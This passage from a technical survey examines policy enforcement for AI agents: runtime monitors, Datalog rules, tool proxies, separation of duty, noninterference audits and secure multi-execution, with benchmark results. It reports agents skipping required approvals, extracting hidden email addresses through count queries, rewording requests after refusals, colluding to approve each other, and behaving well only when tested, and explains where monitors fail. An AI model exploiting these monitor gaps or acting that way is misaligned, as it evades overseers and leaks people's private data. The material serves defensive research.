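His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it rejects any attempt to send a message. The monitor has to store only the part of the history that affects later decisions. For the Chinese Wall, that part is the list of clients whose files the user has opened.

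Rules for the HR assistant differ in whether a finite part of one run can show a violation:

| Rule | Can a finite part of one run show a violation? |
|---|---|
| Never email an outsider after reading payroll data | Yes, when the assistant attempts such an email |
| Never give a whole project team the same day off | Yes, when the assistant attempts to release the last member |
| Answer every question eventually | No, because the answer might still come |
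| Answer every question within an hour | Yes, when the hour has passed |
| Never let Dana's salary influence an email | No, because it depends on what the assistant would have written if her salary were different |

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. It can detect that the one-hour limit has passed, but stopping the assistant won't produce the answer. For the last rule, a monitor can enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all emails after a payroll look-up. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce stricter policies of this kind, which may also reject acceptable runs.

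Owners can add rules to a monitor one at a time. Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all their policies, since stopping additional runs never violates a safety property. But the combined rules may leave the agent nothing useful to do.

### Rules over a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a monitor earlier called PCAS. FORGE records an agent's history as a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow between two events means the earlier one may have influenced the later one. For example, every message in a model's context has an arrow to the message the model writes next. When several agents work at once, the graph separates what could have influenced an action from what merely happened before it. If one agent reads payroll data while another independently books a room, no arrow connects the two events.

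The owner writes rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. This rule forbids a combination:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". FORGE blocks action *a* if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted content may have influenced it, and it may carry a secret. Further rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is itself untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted event, and the rules for secrets work the same way. These definitions are recursive, so they cover chains of dependencies of any length.

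Before each action, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything the action may depend on, then evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission. In tests with 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph correctly records events and their dependencies. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the policy. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but it may omit or misread a condition, so someone has to check the result.

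The developers compared agents with and without FORGE in several settings:

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified files and email | Trials in which the agent sent secrets to an attacker | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Research on drug side effects | Times agents obtained drug-label data without authorisation in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
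| AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The drug study best illustrates a rule about past actions. An agent could query the drug-label database only if a supervisor had approved that instance of the agent. Without FORGE, agents usually skipped the approval. With it, they received a denial, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it.

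On AgentDojo, the protection stopped agents from completing about a fifth of the harmless tasks. The results in the table come from rules that check whether the user asked for an action's effect and where its target came from. When FORGE enforced the label policy from Fides instead, attack success was similar, at 0.6%, but agents completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks. The label policy blocks important actions once untrusted content is in the context, whereas the more specific rules can still allow them.

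Such a rule could stop the manager who subtracts one payroll total from another. It would deny him a total if he already had one for the same group with one person added or removed. But it would miss his attack using a grid of colleagues, because no two of those seven groups differ by just one person. Audit Expert detects both attacks, so where its calculation is possible, it is better than a list of suspicious patterns.

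### Enforcement at the tool boundary and cumulative limits

FORGE has no built-in representation of time, so a limit such as ten emails an hour requires the policy's author to track timestamps. Such limits fit naturally at the boundary between an agent and its tools, which every call has to cross. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, built a proxy that sits at this boundary. They call the approach out-of-band enforcement because it works outside the agent's reasoning.

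The data owner sets limits that apply to every agent, and each agent's own policy can only tighten them. The proxy can deny a call, hold it for someone's approval or narrow a query before the tool runs. It can also remove records and fields from the result before the model reads it. An agent can't choose a more permissive policy, because the platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy.

Millstone and colleagues tested four models on simulated business software. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. With written rules in the prompt, agents failed in 57.6% of trials. When the proxy was added, they failed in 0.2%, but task completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to deny or hold. Agents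 completed 90.0% of the tasks that the proxy was supposed to let through unchanged and 71.7% of those where it was supposed to narrow the request or the result.

The prompt rules mainly changed the agents' final answers. They cut exact disclosures there from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. Using a second model to review the agent's messages had a similar weakness, because the review came after the data had arrived and the changes had taken effect.

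Combinations still got past the proxy. In one trial, the proxy hid email addresses from the agent but let it filter records by them. The agent counted the records whose address contained various pieces of text, and the counts revealed parts of the hidden addresses. Millstone and colleagues recognise this as a modern tracker. In four other trials, the agent worked out an exact address from a person's visible name and the organisation's address format.

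A cap on such queries might have limited the counting. The design includes a gate that compares an agent's history with a threshold, and Millstone and colleagues report using one in production. But the version they released and tested has no working gate, so their results don't show how well cumulative limits work. They specify that the gate must decide calls under the same limit one at a time. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous calls when the limit has room for only one.

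Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells cumulative limits as part of its AgentCore service. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that check a proposed call against earlier calls in the same session. One example permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. Another lets an agent transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up in the past hour. Rules can also count earlier actions or add up the amounts in them.

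A rule that counts approved leave could prevent the HR assistant from giving a whole project team Friday off. It would permit each grant of leave only if enough of the team would still be at work. This controls the forbidden effect directly, without having to predict what someone might infer. But the rules match named fields in a call, so the company would need a leave-booking tool with fields for the project and the date. If the assistant granted leave by free-text email, the rule could not count it reliably.

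The limits also have gaps. A condition can look back at most 24 hours, so the assistant could grant half the leave on Monday and the rest on Wednesday. The count restarts with each new session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS allows only 25 history-based policies per policy engine, with three history conditions in each, which leaves little room for a long list of forbidden combinations.

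Every such rule depends on an accurate record. AWS's rules are written in Dogwood, an open-source language, and InfoQ (2026) lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage among its requirements. The record also becomes sensitive because it gathers an agent's past calls in one place.

### Separation of duty

A cumulative limit can stop the last of many individually harmless steps, but some actions do damage the first time. If an agent pays a false invoice, the money is gone. Businesses have long guarded against this through separation of duty, under which nobody may both propose and approve the same sensitive operation.

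Clark and Wilson based a 1987 model of data integrity on such commercial practices. One of its rules, as Brewer and Nash describe it, grants access through combinations of a user, a program and the data the program may use for that user. A company can let one clerk run the program that prepares payments and another run the program that approves them, without letting either do both. This separation addresses the harm to integrity that the classical definition of the inference problem left out.

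Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested the principle on agents that can run commands and change files. In this system, a planner drafts an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software with fixed rules. It can receive each action as a structured record of the operation and the files involved, which is easier to judge than an arbitrary command.

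Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests exposed weaknesses. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run the replacement. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

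On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when agents could act directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. Separation of duty accounts for only part of this drop, since attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without the sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits what the agent's programs can access. The full system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Instructions alone were far less effective. When Jing told three models to require approval before dangerous operations, the models still permitted 78.1% of those operations.

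Most of Jing's attacks involve one dangerous action, so the results show little about harmless actions that add up to a forbidden effect. An independent approver who sees one leave request at a time would approve them all, just as a per-action guard would. Separation of duty therefore works against this kind of harm only if the approver can see the running total.

The approver also has to be independent. Jing cites an industry warning that agents can get around the principle by routing approvals through one another, but leaves collusion between agents outside the test. If the HR assistant could persuade a second agent to approve its payments, the second role would no longer be an independent check. A gate with fixed rules avoids this problem. A human approver can too, although Millstone and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them automatically.

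Jing's tests also showed that the log can lose records, a practical problem for any rule about past actions. When two processes wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight processes the loss rose to 31.32%. If the record of an agent opening one company's file were lost, a Chinese Wall that relied on the log could let the agent open a competitor's file.

### When nobody can write the rule

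An owner can't list every harmful sequence in advance. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead describes ReDiR, a defence trained on examples to counter users who split a harmful job into requests that each look reasonable. Some earlier defences use a separate model to judge the trajectory before each action, but ReDiR builds this judgement into the agent's own model.

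Before each action, ReDiR uses a trained safety encoder to compress the trajectory so far into a compact numerical representation, then feeds this into the model without changing the model's weights. When the actions so far together form a harmful task, the representation steers the model towards ending the task instead of making the next call.

The training relies on the fact that a model may refuse a harmful job stated openly but carry it out in pieces:

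1. Dai and colleagues split a harmful task into several requests and record the agent's trajectory up to the last one. They discard cases in which the harm has already happened.
2. They show the same model the whole task in explicit form, collect its safe response and check it.
3. They train the encoder so that the model gives this safe response when it sees only the split version.
4. They include harmless tasks in the training so that the agent's normal behaviour changes as little as possible.

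Dai and colleagues tested ReDiR on three small open models. It reduced attack success to below 8%, while the strongest competing defence left it at around 20% to 34%. After training on one type of tool, it kept attack success below 7% on eight other types. Harmful tasks also ended sooner, which cut their running time by up to 89%.

They report that the agents still behaved well on harmless tasks. False alarms matter a great deal for a defence that acts before every step, because they accumulate over long tasks. If the defence wrongly stopped 1% of harmless steps, and these errors were independent, about 40% of fifty-step tasks would end early.

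ReDiR probably works better against destructive actions than against inference. Its training examples come from jobs that the model handles safely when it sees them in full. A model can recognise an order to destroy a company's files as harmful, but it may treat a manager's question about what Dana earns or whether the design department will close as harmless. To protect those secrets, the company would have to create its own training examples, and someone would again have to decide which conclusions are sensitive. The company would also need access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent a model through a cloud service usually don't have.

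## What can be seen only by comparing runs

To check the rule that Dana's salary must never influence an email, someone has to compare runs in which her salary differs.

Pandey and colleagues analyse a similar rule for a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it share when he is free or busy, but not why. The assistant could produce either of these runs:

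| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for the meeting | Find a time for the meeting |
| Free slots | 10 and 11, among others | 10 and 11, among others |
| Reason that another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Each run is acceptable on its own, because the assistant may offer any free slot and neither message mentions an interview. A guard that checks each step (reading the calendar, combining the free slots, sending the proposal) would find no violation. But if the assistant always behaves this way, a colleague who knows its habits can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview, a leak known as an implicit flow.

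### Noninterference and hyperproperties

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, the requirement that this assistant breaks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates it as the condition that removing every command from users with high clearance would change nothing that users with low clearance see. In the scheduling case, the reasons in the calendar correspond to the commands from high-clearance users, and the colleague is the low-clearance user.

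Under noninterference, whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. We therefore can't judge a run by itself, although we could under a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

Clarkson and Schneider therefore introduced the hyperproperty, a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its runs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

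Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k runs, each observed for a finite time, are always enough to prove a violation. The scheduling rule is 2-safety, since runs A and B together prove the violation.

One of their examples resembles the aggregation problem. A system splits a secret into k shares and can output one share at a time, but it must never output all k, even in separate runs. A monitor could enforce this by keeping a record across runs, because all k runs really take place. The scheduling rule is harder to check because the user's calendar contains only one true reason for the busy slot, so someone has to create the second run for comparison.

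### The purpose condition and the main theorem

Pandey and colleagues express the scheduling rule as a condition on S, the set of runs that the agent can produce. For each run t, they define:

- low(t): the declared purpose and other inputs that aren't sensitive
- hi(t): the sensitive context that the agent may read, here the full calendar
- D(hi(t)): the part of that context on which disclosures may depend, here which slots are free
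- obs(t): what the agent discloses
- α(obs(t)): the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient

The condition is that for every pair of runs t and t′ in S,

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

The condition requires the agent to disclose the same things in any two runs that have the same request and the same authorised information. Runs A and B have both in common, but the assistant offers a different slot in each, so it violates the condition. D is a form of declassification. Without it, the assistant couldn't offer any slot, because the free slots also come from the private calendar.

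The main theorem is that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and consider an agent that can produce only that run.
2. The only comparison available is between t and itself. The disclosures are identical, so this agent satisfies the condition.
3. If the monitor flagged t, it would therefore raise a false alarm about a compliant agent.
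4. The same is true of every run, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag any run at all.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decision, so a more capable model or a more detailed log of the run wouldn't help.

The theorem applies only when the policy permits several disclosures and the agent chooses among them. People usually use agents to make such choices. But if the policy requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot in fixed wording, the free slots determine the whole message, and an ordinary monitor can check it.

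### Why randomness makes detection statistical

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task, as the repeated runs in *AgentCIScope* showed.

One problem with the purpose condition is that it is too strict for an agent that makes random choices. If the assistant chose between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin, two runs with the same free slots could differ, but the choice would reveal nothing. For a random agent, the probability of each disclosure should instead stay the same whatever the hidden reason is. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a guard for agents' tool calls, states a similar requirement with a tolerance δ. If two contexts differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell the resulting outputs apart by more than δ. *PACE* uses this requirement as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim that its guard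 meets it.

The second problem is that an auditor can no longer prove anything from a pair of runs. An offer of slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the other could come from the coin-tossing assistant or from one that favours slot 11 when there is an interview. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent. The auditor can only estimate how often the agent makes each choice and compare the frequencies.

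Xu (2026) calculated in *The Oversight Gap* that to detect a difference of ε between two sets of probabilities, an auditor needs a number of runs per condition proportional to 1/ε². If the assistant offers slot 11 half the time before an ordinary meeting and 60% of the time before an interview, ε is 0.1, and the auditor would need nearly 400 runs with each reason at conventional levels of statistical confidence. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about a hundred times as many. If the agent is deterministic and responds differently to the two reasons, one run with each is enough.

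### What existing mechanisms cover

Pandey and colleagues divided the failures of a permission system into eight classes. These include acting outside the user's task, letting labelled data reach a forbidden output, and making disclosures that exceed the user's consent only when added together. The dependence on a hidden reason in the scheduling case is a class of its own, which they call relational purpose. They then rated six existing mechanisms:

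| Mechanism | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | Each action and the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels and dependencies | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

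All six miss relational purpose. Fides and SAFEFLOW cover every other class, but they cover the flow of labelled data only with some false alarms.

The researchers read each mechanism's published design rather than running it, assigned the mechanism to one of several levels of observation, and used a program called AL-Synth to work out which failures a monitor at that level would miss. AL-Synth, which contains no language model, searches a small formal model of an agent for the shortest series of actions that passes every local check but breaks the overall policy. For relational purpose, it runs two copies of the model side by side and looks for pairs of runs with the same authorised inputs but different disclosures. Clarkson and Schneider had shown that this approach works for any k-safety rule, because treating k copies as one system turns the rule into an ordinary safety property.

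AL-Synth's results agreed with an exhaustive search in all 72 combinations of failure class and level of observation. That confirms the calculation on small models but doesn't show how well the real software works, where a bug could make a mechanism perform worse than its rating. Some ratings also look too low, such as the zero for human approval, since a person shown an email addressed to a stranger might well refuse to send it. The intermediate scores depend on how the failures and levels were divided up. The zero coverage of relational purpose is better supported, since it follows from the theorem for any single-run monitor that raises no false alarms.

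They also reproduced the scheduling case in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The guard checked each action's tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and consent. It allowed all three steps in both runs, but a program that compared the runs flagged the difference. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, which could be a harmless way of breaking ties, a deliberate signal or an instruction planted in the calendar.

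### Judges that see one run or two

The next experiment tested whether language models could recognise the problem. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged ten versions of the scheduling case three times each. They first judged every action separately, then saw both runs together.

| What the models judged | Cases flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The scheduling case, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
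| A harmless control, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious violation, one action at a time | 30 for all nine models |
| The scheduling case, both runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

The models blocked the obvious violation, an instruction to forward information to an outsider, so they weren't approving everything. Kimi-K2.6's three blocks probably reflect general caution, because it also blocked a harmless case and never saw the other run when judging single actions. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that a model can miss the problem even when it has all the necessary evidence.

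Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged two runs in which the assistant had made the same offer. A judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30. Xu counted false alarms as well as missed leaks, which makes those experiments more informative on this point.

Xu's monitors watched an assistant that serves several customers. A customer asks for one of his personal details, such as his delivery address, and the assistant gives either the correct value or another customer's. Both values are equally plausible, so the monitor can't tell from a single exchange whether the answer is a leak. Xu scored the monitors by averaging the share of leaks they blocked and the share of correct answers they approved, so guessing would score 50%.

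A monitor can't replace a second run with more careful thought or a longer history. Models that saw one exchange scored 50.5%, and telling them to imagine a second run in which the other customer's data were different left the score at 50.4%. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. They scored 65.8% when they saw a real second run, and 90.0% when they were also given an explicit rule for comparing the two values. In a related test, lengthening a single transcript from 2 turns to 64 left the score at about 50%.

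### Whether live agents commit these failures

The judges assessed runs that the researchers had written. To see whether agents fail in this way themselves, Pandey and colleagues first had Qwen3-30B carry out a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total disclosure. Each action was permitted, but several together could exceed the limit. They ran the agent 60 times with each guard:

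| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up disclosures and blocks any that exceed the limit | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. There was no reason to expect that checking the purpose of each action would help, because every action served the purpose and only the total exceeded the limit. The guard that kept a running total prevented the failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit with any guard.

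This experiment supports cumulative limits, but it doesn't test relational purpose. The total builds up within a single run, so a monitor can catch the violation without comparing runs.

A test of relational purpose on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the free slots the same, varied only the hidden reason, and found no violation in 80 runs. The test also required the agent to share availability in most runs, so that refusals wouldn't be counted as discretion. In two smaller tests of ten runs each, the agent never followed a planted instruction to forward information and never shared more than the user had authorised.

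With no failures in 80 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7%. The bound for each of the smaller tests is 26%. But 80 runs don't rule out a slight preference for one slot, because Xu's calculation implies that detecting a five-point difference in probability takes well over 80.

The result also depends on α, the features of the message that count as a disclosure. An early analysis appeared to show that the hidden reason affected the agent's messages. But when the researchers read the messages, they found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. The apparent effect came from a program that counted a particular word, and the phrasing happened to differ between conditions. They discarded the effect because phrasing wasn't part of α. That seems reasonable for a colleague who only books the meeting.

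Leaving wording out of α would be less reasonable if the reader were looking for secrets. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets in the context of several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, affected harmless-looking outputs enough to reveal information about the secrets. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while keeping a particular word secret. In up to 79% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, a guesser then identified which of two stories came from a model holding that word. Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the word didn't remove the leak, because the avoidance became a clue. An owner who includes wording in α may therefore find violations where Pandey and colleagues found none.

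### Accepting false alarms or auditing pairs of runs

The simplest response to the theorem is to accept false alarms. A guard could block every outgoing message once the assistant has read why the user is busy. It would not need a second run for comparison, but it would also stop nearly all scheduling. A similar rule stopped all the harmless tasks in Shim and colleagues' tests.

If the company had someone review the blocked messages, a reviewer who saw only the offer of slot 11 would have the same problem as the monitor. He couldn't tell whether the assistant would have offered slot 10 if the reason had been different, so he would either approve nearly everything or refuse harmless messages.

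An auditor can also test the agent offline by making copies of a calendar that differ only in the hidden reason, running the agent on each copy with simulated tools, and comparing the results. This doesn't disturb the agent's ordinary work. The main drawback is the number of runs needed, because the auditor has to repeat the comparison for each kind of task and secret, and again whenever the model changes.

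The auditor also has to choose the right pairs of runs. Suppose the HR assistant sends a recruiter the newsletter only if Dana earns more than 70,000. Runs with salaries of 65,000 and 75,000 would expose this, but runs with 72,000 and 75,000 would not. An audit also can't undo a leak that has already happened. Xu warns that a system that detects the test may behave well only during it.

The software could instead make the comparison during ordinary use, by running each request again with the secret changed and holding the message until both runs finish. This at least doubles the computation required, and it doesn't settle what to compare. A rule that flags any difference is unusable, because a model rarely words a message the same way twice.

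Xu tested a narrow comparison, which looked only at the detail the customer had requested, and a broad one, which also covered details mentioned in passing:

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in other details | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A narrow comparison would suit an assistant that fills in a form with one field for the proposed slot. If the agent writes free text, its owner would have to predict where in the text a secret might appear.

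### Generating each message from authorised data

A third reply is to prevent the leak, so that nobody has to detect it. In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running a program once for each security level, under three rules:

1. Each run produces output only at its own level.
2. Each run receives the real inputs at or below its level, and default values in place of any inputs above it.
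3. If a higher run needs an input from a lower level, it reuses the one that the lower run obtained. A user therefore doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

For the scheduling assistant, a low run would receive a calendar that shows only "busy" or "free", and only this run could write to the colleague. A high run would receive the full calendar and report to the user. The proposal couldn't depend on the interview, because the low run that wrote it would have no information about the interview.

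Devriese and Piessens proved that every program in their simple model language satisfies noninterference when run this way. A program that already satisfied it gives the same output as before, if it finishes. A program that leaks still runs, but its output changes. In one of their examples, a script in a web-based email service secretly adds the text of a user's email to a request for a banner image. Under secure multi-execution, the script still requests the image, but the request contains a default value instead of the email's text.

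In tests on JavaScript programs with two security levels, running the levels one after the other generally took at least twice as long as a normal run. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory used. An agent would probably show a similar pattern, but parallel runs wouldn't reduce the bill for the extra model calls.

Running time can rise steeply with the number of separate secrets. Algehed and Flanagan (2020) proved in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* that any method that guarantees noninterference without changing already secure programs is equivalent to multi-execution, apart from a polynomial difference in running time. If the method treats the program as a black box, the time grows exponentially with the number of people or groups whose data it must keep apart. Twenty employees with separate secrets can form more than a million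 groups. An agent that writes to only a few kinds of recipient could probably manage with a few runs, but guaranteeing noninterference for all possible recipients would be impractical.

The loss of usefulness is easier to overlook. The user might want a free hour after the interview, and the low run can't take that into account. He could tell it to prefer slot 11, but he would then be deliberately releasing some information about his calendar. *Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, extends the method to allow this kind of declassification.

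Randomness is also a problem, because the original proof covers only deterministic programs. The low run might offer the colleague slot 10 while the high run tells the user that it offered slot 11. The software can prevent this by giving the high run a copy of the low run's message, which is safe because information may flow from low to high.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts the idea of isolated runs to agents. It describes a small programming language in which an agent can copy a model's conversation, clear it, or continue it separately from the rest. A computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The proof doesn't cover information leaked by whether a run finishes.

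Few agent systems meet this condition. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, acknowledges that its design would violate the condition, because untrusted data can affect which branch of a plan the agents follow and so change what an outsider sees.

Of the three replies, generating messages from authorised data seems best when the owner can separate that data cleanly, as with free and busy times. It takes about one extra run and doesn't depend on detecting a leak as it happens. When a task needs the protected data, as when an assistant weighs several people's private constraints to choose a date, paired audits are more practical, although they can only estimate how much leaks.

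### Authorised totals that reveal a secret

None of these replies stops the manager who subtracts one payroll total from another. Strict noninterference would stop the manager, but only by forbidding the payroll tool to report any totals, since every total depends on protected salaries. To keep the tool useful, the company has to include the permitted totals in D, the information that disclosures may depend on.

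Suppose D includes the total salary of ten employees and the total for the same ten plus Dana. Dana's salary must then be the same in any two runs with the same D. The purpose condition never compares a run in which she earns 72,000 with one in which she earns 65,000, so it allows an agent to email her exact salary to the manager. Secure multi-execution would fail in the same way, because the run that writes to the manager would receive both totals as authorised inputs. Before relying on either method, the company would have to use an auditor such as Audit Expert to check that the data in D are safe to release together.

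## Adaptive choice, outside knowledge and many identities

When an auditing system such as Audit Expert finds a set of payroll totals safe to release, the finding depends on two assumptions, that the inquirer knows none of the salaries beforehand and that he gets all his answers through one account the system can track. Some other controls also depend on the assumption that he will ask roughly the questions their designers expected. An agent can violate all three assumptions in ordinary work, because it chooses each step after seeing the last result, can search the web, and may use several accounts, sub-agents and sessions.

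### Choosing each request after seeing the last answer

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's next action as a random draw:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory so far, and Mₜ is the memory that the agent keeps between tasks and sessions. The trajectory includes every earlier answer and refusal. Each request is therefore adaptive, meaning that it can depend on all of them. Some controls keep their guarantees under these conditions and others don't:

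| Control | Does the protection survive adaptive choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable auditing, including Audit Expert | Yes | It checks each query against the whole history, and its refusals reveal nothing new |
| Differential privacy with a filter | Yes | The budget holds even if the inquirer decides as he goes |
| Labels and joins | Yes, for secrets that labels can express | Any sequence of permitted flows is itself permitted |
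| Advanced composition used as a running total | No | The inquirer can stop at a moment when the loss exceeds the limit |
| Rules against suspicious patterns | No | The inquirer can use a pattern that nobody listed |
| Trained monitors and declassifiers | Unknown | Researchers scored them on fixed cases |

The proofs behind the "yes" rows cover every question the inquirer could ask next, so he gains nothing by choosing his questions cleverly. A monitor's test score covers only the test cases. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of forbidden requests, and an agent rewords its request after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would probably succeed. An agent that learned from the refusals would probably need fewer.

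Lists of fixed rules have a related weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which the same rules caught many attacks on some models and few on others. The rules worked well only where failures fell into a few recurring patterns.

### How adaptive questions wear out a sample

Adaptive choice also limits how many questions a database can answer correctly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied an analyst who uses a random sample of n records to learn about the population it came from. For example, a large employer might survey 10,000 of its workers to estimate percentages for its whole workforce to within five points.

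If the analyst writes down all m questions before seeing any answers, the sample averages work extremely well. For an error of at most τ, he needs a number of records proportional to only

log m / τ²

By a standard bound, 10,000 records are enough to answer about 10²⁰ such questions with a 95% chance that every answer is within five percentage points of the true value.

If an analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, exact averages from a sample of n records may stop being close to the averages for the whole workforce after roughly n questions. One way to cause this uses Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack. The analyst asks enough fixed questions to recover nearly the whole sample, then adapts once, asking what share of the workforce has a record identical to one of those recovered. The share is close to 100% in the sample but may be close to zero in a much larger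 and varied workforce.

Dwork and colleagues point to a milder version in Kaggle's data-analysis competitions. Entrants submit models, see their scores on a hidden test set, and submit improved models. When the organisers then score the entries on unused data, the results often show that entrants had fitted their models to the quirks of the first test set.

The remedy, which came from privacy research, is to add independent noise to each answer. The system can then answer about n² adaptive questions accurately. The noise makes the answers differentially private, so anything the analyst computes from them, including the choice of the next question, is differentially private too. That choice can't depend much on any one record, which prevents the analyst from tailoring a question to the peculiarities of the sample.

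Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, and for a fixed error, the results compare as follows:

| How the analyst asks and the system answers | Questions answered accurately from n records |
|---|---|
| Fixed questions, exact averages | Exponentially many |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | About n |
| Adaptive questions, independent noise | About n² |
| Adaptive questions, a much slower noisy method | Nearly exponentially many |

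The slower method takes time proportional to the number of possible records, which doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Dwork and colleagues also found a fast method for analysts who adapt only occasionally. It can answer exponentially many questions if they come in far fewer than n rounds, with the questions in each round fixed in advance. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the bounds and extended the theory to a much larger family of statistics.

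Steinke and Ullman proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) that no fast method can do substantially better than n². The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires records with many attributes, because a sample much larger than the number of possible records closely resembles the population and can be used to answer every question.

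Their attack adapts a method for tracing pirated copies. Suppose a company streams a television series with a different watermark for each subscriber, and several subscribers mix their copies to make a pirated one. With a fixed set of watermarks, the company can be sure of tracing only one of these pirates. If it sees each pirated episode before it sends the next, it can cut off each pirate it identifies until it has caught them all. In the attack on a database, the questions correspond to the watermarks and the sampled records correspond to the pirates. The analyst works out from the answers which records are in the sample, then asks a question on which the sample misrepresents the population.

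These limits describe when answers stop being accurate about a population, but an exact answer can expose someone long before that. The HR company has twenty employees, so n² is 400, yet the manager can work out Dana's salary from only two totals.

Under the same assumptions, Steinke and Ullman also prove that any fast system that accurately answers on the order of n² adaptive questions reveals essentially its whole sample. Below roughly that number, a system that adds suitable noise can still offer differential privacy. The result therefore gives owners a limit on accurate answers beyond which secrecy is impossible, but it does not identify a safe number of exact answers.

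### Why no useful release is safe against all outside knowledge

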